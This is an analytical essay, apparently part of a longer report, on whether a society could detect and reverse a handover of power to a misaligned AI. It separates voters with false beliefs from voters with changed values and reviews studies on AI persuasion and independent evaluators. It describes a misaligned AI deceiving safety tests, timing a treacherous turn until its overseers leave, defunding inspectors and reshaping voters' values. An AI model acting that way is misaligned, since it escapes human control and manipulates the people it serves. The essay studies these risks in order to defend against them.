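Explaining why a belief spreads doesn't show that it is false, since people can also accept a true belief because it comforts them. Kulveit grants this and sets aside whether successionism is true, although he thinks it is false and dangerous and lists counterarguments in an appendix. His account also applies to his own side, since defending humanity against machines casts people as heroes too. Believing that AI will never matter much is also at least as comforting as believing that it should inherit the world.

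If successionism would spread through AI companies whether or not it was true, its popularity there is weak evidence for it. Outsiders would have to judge the arguments themselves.

This explanation is plausible but largely untested. Kulveit predicts that the pressure will be strongest among people close to AI development, and will grow as human-level AI approaches. The contrast between the Blue Rose poll and the symposium in New York fits the first prediction, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that people who already like the idea of succession are more likely to go into AI. Following the same people before and after they joined AI companies would help distinguish the two explanations.

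### How far values can move

Ruth changed over ten years, but experiments on AI influence usually last minutes. In a well-known one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They tended to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey also leaned that way.

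The assistant only suggested text and never presented itself as trying to persuade anyone. People seem to have been influenced partly by what they had written with its help. If hundreds of millions of people used assistants whose suggestions slightly favoured AI rule, each might take the resulting view for their own.

But an opinion about social media depends partly on beliefs about what social media does, as well as on final values, and the survey didn't separate the two. The chatbot experiment that changed moral judgments for at least 14 days came closer to measuring final values, but it too measured judgments on particular questions. Neither study shows that AI can make someone stop caring about self-government.

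Adults' views also appear hard to change for good. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) examined surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions several times. On most questions, people's answers varied around a settled position instead of shifting permanently. If deep values are at least as stable as these attitudes, a small effect in an experiment may fade long before it adds up to a change like Ruth's.

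This is a good reason not to simply multiply the effect of a ten-minute conversation by the number of conversations in ten years. But the surveys measured stability when nobody had a persuasive companion available at all hours, so they can't show how people would respond to one.

Attitudes sometimes change greatly within a generation. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. Many of the people who changed their minds had probably always valued fairness and love, and came to apply those values to a group they had left out. Successionists who call a preference for humans a prejudice are asking people to extend their values to AIs in a similar way. Someone could do this without giving up any deep value, and then conclude that it is unfair to deny AIs power.

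A society's values can also change while each adult's stay the same, because older people die and younger ones replace them. A child who was eight when the AI began advising Ruth's country would be eighteen by the referendum, and might never have become attached to human self-government. There are no long-term studies of people who have grown up with such systems.

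## Whether observers could tell which route is at work

Suppose a statistics office in the country with the referendum wants to know, before polling day, why support for AI rule has grown. It has to notice that attitudes have shifted, work out whether people's beliefs or their values moved, and show whether the shift is a mistake. These are separate tasks, but it is easy to call all of them "detection" and conclude that false reassurance must be easier to detect than changed values. The usual argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

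1. False reassurance depends on a false belief about the AI.
2. People can check a false belief against the facts.
3. Changed values need not involve any false belief about the AI, so there may be no fact to check them against.
4. Therefore false reassurance is easier to detect.

The first and third steps follow from the definitions. The second is true in principle but may be useless in practice, because the fact that would correct Martin is hidden inside the AI. A misaligned system can pass safety tests, so people may discover the misalignment only after the handover, when knowing about it no longer helps.

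Observers could detect Ruth's change in values more easily. Suppose the office asks every year whether elected people should govern even if an AI would do the job equally well, and the share saying yes falls from 80% to 40% over ten years. The office has found a large shift in values without knowing anything about the AI. It could also ask whether people think the AI is safe, and see that share rise from 30% to 75%, but it would see the same rise in a country whose AI really was aligned. Ten years of good advice is a normal reason to trust an adviser more, so the rise would alarm few people. The fall to 40% should be more surprising, because good advice is a much less obvious reason to stop caring about self-government.

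The office's staff might mistake the fall for progress if their own values had drifted too, but a foreigner could still read the figures.

The usual argument is therefore right about the third task at most. Someone who discovered the AI's goals could show that Martin is wrong, but no discovery about the AI would show that Ruth is wrong. This difference helps only if someone discovers the goals in time.

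### Evidence from conversations with Claude

The study by Sharma and colleagues is the most useful evidence on this question because they looked for distorted beliefs and distorted values in the same conversations. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out exchanges such as routine coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a sample that people also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

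The study's three kinds of distortion match the three versions of the forest example. The false belief about the land is "reality distortion", the pressure to adopt a new view of what matters is "value judgment distortion", and the public comment that misstates the person's position is "action distortion". The researchers first rated each conversation's *potential*, meaning whether it could lead to such a distortion. Where the potential was moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. The table combines those results with the rates of severe potential in Anthropic's summary of the study.

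| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | About 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that intelligence agencies were following them, told users that their partners were "toxic" and that they must leave, or wrote messages to family members that users apparently sent word for word. Users had mostly asked for these verdicts and scripts, and rarely objected when they got them.

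The percentages in the last column amount to about 720 conversations with signs of distorted beliefs and 270 with signs of distorted actions. The zero for values is largely due to what the researchers counted, so it doesn't show that AI rarely changes what people care about. For a distorted belief, users had to have come to believe something false and shown it, for example by saying that the AI had opened their eyes, whether or not they regretted it. For a distorted value, they had to have adopted the value because of the AI and then regretted or disowned it. If someone thought over the AI's view and felt that it had become their own, the rating model's instructions classed this as genuine moral learning. Ruth endorses her new values, so the study would not have counted her.

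Sharma and colleagues also required regret for distorted actions and still found about 270 cases, so the requirement alone can't explain the zero. Timing probably matters too. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Someone who messages a former partner can regret it while the chat is still open, but someone who slowly takes on an AI's idea of what matters may not regret it for years, and has no particular reason to go back and tell the AI.

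The measure of false beliefs would also have missed Martin. The rating model could detect an invented diagnosis or an implausible conspiracy because it had some information about the truth. To detect a user's false belief that Claude was safe, it would have needed information showing that Claude was unsafe. The rater was also a Claude model, so if Claude had been misaligned, the rater might have been too.

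The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with signs of an actual false belief were rated positively more often than average, even when users seemed to have acted on the belief. Conversations with signs of distorted values or actions were rated positively much less often.

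This counts against the usual argument that false beliefs, rather than changed values, will be discovered. The people who held false beliefs were mostly satisfied, so their complaints would not have revealed the problem. But the ratings don't show that changed values are easier to discover. Regret was one of the main signs of distorted values and actions, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Someone who had acquired a new value and liked it would not have been in that group, and might have been as pleased as the people who believed in conspiracies. A company that relied on user ratings to find people like Ruth and Martin would probably find neither, since both would be happy with the AI.

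### What people's choices reveal

If satisfaction is a poor guide, the office could look at what people do instead. An ordinary vote doesn't distinguish Ruth from Martin, but a ballot that incorporates the disclosure test might. Suppose voters could approve a law that gives the AI power only if an inspection finds it misaligned. Ruth would vote for the law and Martin would vote against it.

But such a ballot would not distinguish Martin from another voter, Owen. Like Ruth, Owen still puts the probability that the AI is aligned at 0.3. He used to value misaligned AI rule 60 points below human rule, and now values it only about 7 points below, at 53. AI rule is now worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 53 = 67 to him, so he votes yes in the referendum. He votes no on the law because he would still slightly prefer human rule to rule by an AI he knew was misaligned.

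Owen would vote with Martin on every law that gives power to people or to the AI depending on whether the AI is aligned. Martin's odds that the AI is aligned are nine times Owen's, but Owen thinks he has only a ninth as much to lose if it isn't, so these differences cancel out. Observers therefore couldn't tell from such votes that Martin's beliefs had changed, whereas Owen's values had.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. They often infer beliefs from bets, reasoning that someone who would rather win £100 if it rains than if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. That works only if £100 is worth the same to that person either way. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won if it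 happened. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would get it wrong.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991) show in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that the problem is general. An observer can raise the probability that a person seems to assign to an event, shrink the person's utilities in that event to match, and still predict exactly the same choices. Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that the ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew how the person would choose between every possible pair of bets.

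Bets on whether the AI is aligned would be an especially misleading guide to what people believe. Under a misaligned AI, money might be worth very little, and nobody might be left to pay the winners. Someone who thought the AI was probably misaligned could therefore sensibly prefer to bet that it is aligned, so the bets would make a country full of worried people look reassured.

Tsakas's solution is to have people bet on a related question in which they have no further stake. An earlier version of the work, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. A doctor has predicted that he will, but she learns that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are random. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she has no reason to care whether the doctor was a charlatan.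 Her bets about the doctor in each case therefore reveal what she believes about him, and the observer can use them to work out her belief about her husband's recovery.

The office could try the same thing with an inspector who has reported that the AI is safe. It tells voters that there is a 50% chance the inspector is a fraud who writes reports at random. Suppose one voter's bets show that she would think the inspector 75% likely to be genuine if the AI turned out to be aligned, and 12.5% likely if it turned out to be misaligned. Those figures average 50% only if she now thinks the AI is 60% likely to be aligned:

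0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%

Out of 100 such cases, the inspector would be a fraud in 50. In 15 of those 50 the AI would be aligned, since 15 is a quarter of 60. If she knew the inspector was a fraud, she would put the probability that the AI is aligned at 15 ÷ 50, or 0.3. A fraud's report is no evidence about the AI, so 0.3 is also the probability she assigned before reading it.

This method is ingenious, but it assumes that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, or that the office has extra data to correct for the ways they don't. A bigger difficulty is that nobody could settle the bets until everyone knew whether the AI was aligned, so before the handover the office could only ask people how they would bet.

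All of these methods also assume that people choose sensibly, given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a set of preferences and a "planner", the process that turns preferences into actions, including any biases. They show that any preferences can fit any behaviour if the observer can assume any planner. Ruth's yes vote could come from a woman who wants AI rule and is good at getting what she wants, or from one who hates AI rule and reliably picks whatever she hates most.

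Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the second account is about as simple as the first by a standard measure, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the first account only has to reverse both the preferences and the planner to describe the second. The second account therefore can't be rejected as needlessly complicated by this measure. Some of the simplest accounts are absurd, for example that Ruth has no preferences and merely does whatever she does.

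People judge each other's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which observation alone can't supply, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice. Those assumptions are good enough for most purposes, such as ruling out the idea that Ruth votes for whatever she hates most.

They are less helpful in deciding whether an AI has manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a manipulated person's behaviour fits at least two accounts. In one, she has new preferences and is acting on them rationally. In another, her preferences are unchanged and the AI has overridden them. Ruth might say that she has changed her mind, while her sister insists that the real Ruth would have voted no. The sisters could agree about everything Ruth has ever done and still disagree about whether her preferences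 have changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player who has a strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he will probably win. Her belief and her aim differ in the two cases, but her move is the same. In practice, they say, an observer could tell the cases apart by watching how she plays when she knows his hand. The statistics office can't show voters the AI's real aims, but it can ask what they would do if they knew them.

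### Asking about beliefs and values separately

Baccelli argues that choices alone can't completely solve the problem when people can't influence the events in question. Dreze and Rustichini, in a survey of the theory, also turn to hypothetical preferences in that case. In the method Baccelli favours, an interviewer asks people to compare imaginary prospects and tells them how likely each outcome is, so their own beliefs about the likelihoods don't affect their answers. For the referendum, three questions would be enough to tell Martin, Ruth and Owen apart.

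| Question | Martin | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the AI is aligned? | 79% | 30% | 30% |
| Would you choose human rule, or rule by an AI with a 30% chance of being aligned? | Human rule | AI rule | AI rule |
| Would you choose human rule, or rule by an AI that you knew was misaligned? | Human rule | AI rule | Human rule |

The last question is the disclosure test, which groups Owen with Martin. The second question shows that Owen's values have changed, because at the start all three would have refused a 30% chance.

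Real answers would be harder to interpret. Baccelli concedes that the meaning of such preferences is doubtful, since they are often between options that no one could actually face as a choice. Martin believes that the AI is probably safe, and he may not set that belief aside just because a questionnaire asks him to. If he answered the second question with his own AI in mind, he would choose AI rule and look like Owen.

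The word "misaligned" would also be a problem, because one respondent might imagine an AI that spends too much on roads and another an AI that lets people starve. The office would do better to describe a specific outcome, such as an AI that keeps the country prosperous for twenty years and then stops supplying food to people it has no use for. Many people who had said yes to a "misaligned" AI would presumably say no to that one.

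People's accounts of their own values are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers. The office could randomize the order to even out the effect across the country, but it still wouldn't know which of any one person's answers to believe.

Beliefs and values can also influence each other. Tsakas cites studies in which people overestimated the chances of political events they wanted, although the same measurement problem may have distorted some of those results. If Ruth wants AI rule, she may gradually persuade herself that the AI is safe, and her answer to the first question might rise from 30% towards Martin's 79%. The office would then record a change in belief that her change in values had caused. Her answer to the last question would still show that her values had changed.

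She might not answer honestly. If the AI commands the police, people who dread it might be afraid to say so and claim to welcome it. Making the survey anonymous would help only if people believed it was anonymous. The office should also not let the AI run the survey or analyse the answers.

A more realistic disclosure test would show a random half of the respondents a convincing report that the AI had failed an inspection, and compare their voting intentions with the other half's. If support barely fell, that would suggest changed values. But it could also mean that people hadn't believed the report, so the office would have to ask them afterwards how likely they thought the AI was to be aligned. Giving thousands of voters a false report just before a referendum would also be hard to justify, even if the office corrected it the same day, because some of them would probably go on half believing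 it.

### Following people over time

A single survey records people's current views but not how they came to hold them. Someone who answers exactly as Ruth does may have held those views since childhood. Ruth's own memory is unreliable too, because people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think. To find out whether her values changed, the office would need answers she gave before she began using the AI.

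It would also have to question the same people each time. With a new sample each year, a fall in support for self-government might only mean that younger voters had replaced older ones who had died. Two rounds would not be enough, because many people's answers vary even when their underlying position is settled. A third round, some years later, would show whether an apparent change had lasted.

Sharma and colleagues' figures show how hard it is to interpret a trend without following the same people. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. As the models improved, users may also have complained less about simple failures, which would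 have raised the share of troubling conversations. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

Following the same people over time would remove some of these doubts but raise others. People drop out of long surveys, and those who have come to rely heavily on an AI may drop out at a different rate from everyone else. Words also change meaning. After an AI has advised the government for ten years, "letting AI run the country" might describe something much more familiar than it did at the start, so a person could answer differently without having changed their values.

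A lasting change could still have causes other than AI, such as a corruption scandal. Observers could estimate the AI's part by comparing heavy users with light users. Suppose support for self-government falls 30 points among heavy users, from 80% to 50%, and 10 points among light users, from 84% to 74%. The estimated effect of heavy use is the difference, 20 points.

That estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They may not have, since people who avoid AI might be older or already distrust it. The AI can also influence light users through the news and their friends. If it indirectly caused their 10-point fall too, its true effect on heavy users was 30 points, and the comparison understates it by a third. The more an AI has changed a society, the harder it is to find unaffected people for comparison.

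Random assignment would deal with the first of these problems. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, along with interviews and studies that follow users across many conversations. Researchers could randomly choose some volunteers to receive an AI companion for six months, and ask all the volunteers the three questions before and after. Such a trial could detect a fast change but would probably miss one that took ten years. A government could get a longer comparison by introducing its AI adviser region by region in a random order, though the comparison would end when the last region received it.

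Suppose such a trial found that living with the adviser raised people's estimate of its safety by 20 points. The office would know that the adviser had caused the rise, but somebody would have to examine the AI to find out whether the new beliefs were false. If the trial had instead found a fall in support for self-government, examining the AI could show whether it had meant to cause the fall, but not whether the old values were better.

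## Whether either route could be reversed in time

Suppose the country hands its budget, power grid and police to the AI, and its people then have second thoughts. They might need to reverse three things: an attitude, such as Martin's confidence in the AI or Ruth's wish for AI rule; the decision to let the AI govern; and the loss of power itself. A parliament or a second referendum could formally overturn the decision, but people regain power only when engineers can run the grid again and the police take orders from ministers.

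Reversing one of these doesn't guarantee that the others will be reversed. By 2022, polls regularly found that more Britons thought leaving the European Union was a mistake than thought it was right, but Britain stayed out. In the country with the referendum, voters could change their minds, win a second vote and then find that nobody was able to carry out the result. A court could also annul the first vote on a technicality while Ruth still wanted the AI to govern.

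The idea that only false reassurance is reversible rests on four premises:

1. Martin accepts AI rule because of a false belief about the AI.
2. Evidence can correct a false belief.
3. Ruth's support doesn't depend on a false belief about the AI, so she sees nothing to correct.
4. People don't give up a value unless they see something wrong with it.

If all four claims are true, Martin could change back and Ruth couldn't. The first is true by definition, but the others have exceptions. The claims concern only attitudes, and even together they don't imply that Martin would change his mind while the country could still act on it.

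### Correcting a false belief

Misinformation can keep influencing people after they learn that it was wrong. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Most remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another cause, such as arson.

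For years Martin has attributed the AI's good advice to its good intentions, so telling him only that the AI is misaligned would similarly leave the advice unexplained. A better correction would also explain why a misaligned AI would give good advice.

Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on average. One meta-analysis, which statistically combined many studies, found no significant effect from correcting misinformation about science. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced that result in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, but the effect became significant when they combined the studies in other ways. Chan and Albarracin continue the dispute in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) write in *Just the Facts* that corrections of conspiracy theories and similar misinformation usually have modest effects,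 which often shrink or vanish among committed believers.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, provides the best-known evidence that such beliefs can change. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something else with it. The counterarguments reduced belief by about 20% on average. In the first of two experiments, 27% of those who heard them ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not significantly rebounded ten days or two months later.

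The paper originally reported 2,190 participants. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about inconsistent screening and errors in the public dataset. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 2,044 people in its main analyses and still shows a 20% fall in conspiracy beliefs that persists at two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

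A 20% fall would lower Martin's p from 0.79 to 0.63, which would not change his vote because he accepts AI rule at anything above 0.6. The conversation also had less effect on people who considered their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 17 points for everyone in the first experiment. If Martin had spent a year defending his vote, he might respond more like them.

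Newer experiments suggest that people change their minds mainly because of the evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues repeated the conversations with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time. The effect survived when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning. In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no significant difference in the effect when the researchers presented the AI as a human expert. This is encouraging for a country that can't ask its AI to expose its own misalignment, because human inspectors with good enough evidence might persuade people about as well as an AI could.

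The experiment closest to Martin's situation promoted a false belief and then tried to correct it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points on average. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

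This shows that people can reject a false belief that an AI has just given them. But the participants had held the belief for only a few minutes, had done nothing important because of it, and received a correction from someone who knew exactly which claims were false. Martin would have held his for years, and the people who could correct him might know only that an inspection had gone badly.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested corrections while the facts were still unclear. They recruited people with conspiratorial views within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and by about 6 points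 more than reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when there was no clear official explanation, the AI conversation did not significantly increase trust in the official account.

These people were somewhat less conspiratorial about a second assassination attempt on Trump two months later. But the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks afterwards. Correcting one false belief might therefore do little to protect people against the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that people who had used an AI to tell true information from false became less accurate, over four weeks, at judging new items on their own. A population that had relied on AI to check information might be slow to do so without it.

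### How long persuasion by AI lasts

If corrections last, false reassurance may last too. Several experiments have followed people for long enough to show how quickly AI's influence fades.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) gave 811 Americans a short conversation with a chatbot about US support for Ukraine. One version tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale, while the control version tried not to change their opinions. The persuasive version brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle on average, although most didn't change their answer. About a month later, Walter questioned 70% of them again in a survey that looked like an unrelated study, to make them less likely to give the answer they thought he wanted.

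The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In that study, AI systems changed participants' political opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, only the AI's effect was still detectable.

Two experiments came closer to measuring values or character. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with an AI that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. People moved towards the outlook of the AI they had talked to. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that people became more willing in general to accept that they might be wrong.

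| What the AI changed | Source | Last follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2 months | No significant rebound |
| UK political opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| UK political opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Opinion on Ukraine | Walter | About 1 month | A statistically significant effect |
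| Moral outlook | Lyu and colleagues | 2 weeks | About 60% of the gap between groups for rules, 75% for consequences |
| Intellectual humility | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 2 weeks | The whole effect |

The values in these experiments don't look obviously more permanent than the beliefs. However, two weeks is a short time, and the moral experiment used the same 20 dilemmas throughout, so people may have remembered some of their answers. The largest falls were in political opinions, which can depend on both beliefs and values.

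A conversation's influence seems to fade more slowly as time passes. If people kept 40% of the effect each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but about a seventh remained in the longest follow-up. This comparison is loose because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, but a small part of the influence may last much longer than the rest.

Martin's false confidence may not wear off on its own, because he will probably talk to the AI every day, whereas the persuasion in these experiments ended after a conversation or a few sessions. Corrections can fade too. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that an AI tutor at first corrected myths better than a textbook did, but its advantage shrank within two months. If campaigners correct Martin once and the AI goes on reassuring him, he may become falsely confident again.

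### Finding out too late

Even a perfect correction is useless if the evidence comes too late, and a misaligned AI has good reason to delay it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals only when nobody can stop it. The turn would persuade almost anyone in Martin's position. If he saw the AI seize the food supply or turn the police on the government, his p would fall to zero, but by then he couldn't stop the AI.

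Whether the misalignment is discovered in time depends on how quickly people can respond. Suppose the engineers and officials who knew the old systems stay for 24 months after the handover, so the country can withdraw power from the AI during that period. Suppose also that correcting public belief takes 12 months from the day inspectors discover the misalignment. Inspectors would then need to discover it by month 12. If they discover it at month 10, the public will know the truth by month 22. If they discover it at month 18, the public won't know until month 30, six months too late, even though Martin's belief is equally correctable in both cases.

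That assumes the country can act as soon as the public knows the truth. If a second referendum took three months and retaking the grid and police took another five, inspectors would have to discover the misalignment by month 4, and discovery at month 10 would be too late.

However, the country might not have to wait for everyone to change their minds. If the first vote passed by 60% to 40%, a second vote could reverse it if slightly more than one in six yes voters changed sides. A government could also suspend the AI on strong evidence and persuade the public afterwards, though ministers who had relied on the AI for years might also need persuading.

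If the discovery were equally likely to come at any time in the 24 months, the country would have a 50% chance of making it by month 12. But if a system planning a treacherous turn knew when the engineers were leaving, it would behave well until then, whether they left at month 24 or month 60.

The longer wait would still help the country, because the AI would have to hide its goals for longer. Suppose inspectors have a 3% chance each month of discovering the misalignment. They would have about a 31% chance of discovering it by month 12, the deadline in the original example. If the country could withdraw power for 60 months, the deadline would be month 48, and the chance would rise to about 77%. But these figures assume that the monthly chance doesn't fall, and an AI that controls the budget could lower it by cutting the inspectors' funding.

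A treacherous turn might also fail. An AI might act too early because it overestimated its own strength or expected a rival to act first. A failed attempt could give people evidence of its misalignment while they could still act on it.

### Whether changed values are permanent

People abandon values they once held completely, often without anyone refuting them. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied recruitment to the Unification Church, whose followers many outsiders believed were brainwashed. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she found that about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops did not join. Most who joined left voluntarily within about two years. Someone who misses their family or tires of the work can lose a commitment without first deciding it was a mistake.

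People can leave a movement without giving up its values, however. The psychologist John Horgan, who interviewed former members of terrorist groups for *Walking Away from Terrorism* (2009), distinguishes disengagement, which is giving up violence, from deradicalisation, which is giving up the views behind it. Many people disengage without deradicalising. Ruth might similarly stop campaigning for the AI but still want it to govern.

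People's original values can also return only in part. Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former white supremacists in the United States for *Addicted to Hate* (2017). Many still had unwanted racist thoughts and reactions, sometimes years after rejecting the movement.

These cases show that changed values aren't always permanent, but they are weak evidence that Ruth would recover. People who leave a sect or an extremist group usually return to a society that never shared its values. They may have parents who still disagree with the group and employers who don't care about it. If most of Ruth's country changed with her, she would have fewer such people to go back to. She also couldn't leave an AI that ran the grid the way she could leave a church.

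A whole society can recover as generations replace one another. In 1951, around four in ten West Germans told pollsters that Germany had done best between 1933 and 1939, but by 1963 only about one in ten did. The drop may partly reflect beliefs about prosperity. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found a more lasting effect in surveys from 1996 and 2006, in which Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later.

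Germany shows that a society can move away from what a regime taught it, though some of those taught as children may never fully do so. But foreign armies removed the German regime before attitudes changed, whereas Ruth's country would need attitudes to change first. If a misaligned AI still ran the schools, each new generation might be further from the old values than the last.

Ruth might also change her mind after living under the rule she had voted for. She values misaligned AI rule at 70, but going hungry under it might lower that figure faster than any argument. Like Martin's evidence from a treacherous turn, this experience would probably come after the country had lost the power to act.

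### When no discovery starts the clock

In the timing example, the 12 months of correction begin when inspectors discover that the AI is misaligned. That discovery gives Martin a reason to reconsider. Ruth has always thought misalignment likely, so the announcement at month 10 doesn't begin a correction for her.

If leaked records showed that the AI had deliberately flattered a person into wanting AI rule, she might resent it and begin to question her new values. Or she might answer that people have always influenced one another and that she is glad of the result. Such records may not exist if nobody intended the change.

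The statistics office could warn people by publishing the fall in support for self-government. But if most people shared Ruth's values, the warning would matter mainly to the minority whose values had never changed, and they would still have to persuade everyone else.

Suppose Ruth's values could change back, but only as slowly as they first changed, over ten years. A reversal finishing by month 24 after the handover would have had to begin eight years before the handover. She was then two years into her change and still held most of her old values, so she might have seen where she was heading as a loss and wanted to stop. By the referendum, when reversal was much more necessary, she no longer saw a need for it.

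If Ruth's values could recover in 12 months, the deadline would be month 12, the same as for correcting Martin. The country would still need a reason to start. Scheduling a second referendum in advance for month 12, a form of precommitment, would at least make people reconsider without waiting for a discovery. But Ruth would probably vote yes again, for the same reason that asking Bob again may not undo reward lock-in.

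The country may not have to change Ruth's values back to end AI rule. Suppose 60% of voters chose AI rule, 35% for Martin's reasons and 25% for Ruth's. If inspectors discovered the misalignment at month 10 and the public believed them by month 22, only the 25% would still want AI rule, and a second vote would reject it by three to one. But if 55% had voted for Ruth's reasons and only 5% for Martin's, the same discovery would correct the false beliefs in time but still leave a 55% majority in favour, so the AI would stay in power.

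## Which defences work against which route

A defence against false reassurance has to make Martin's estimate of the AI's safety more accurate, or stop the handover from depending on that estimate. Ruth's estimate was not the problem, so a defence against changed values has to protect those values before they change, or make it harder for a country to act on the new ones.

### Inspectors inside the companies

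Independent evaluation addresses Martin's problem most directly, because someone with no stake in the AI examines it and publishes the result. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research studies whether models work against their developers, and its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why these tests aren't enough. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because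 that problem arose much earlier in development.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

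*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had earlier, stricter terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

Redaction became a bigger issue in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't easily judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

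METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a good sign, since Martin would learn nothing from an inspector who agreed with the company regardless of the evidence.

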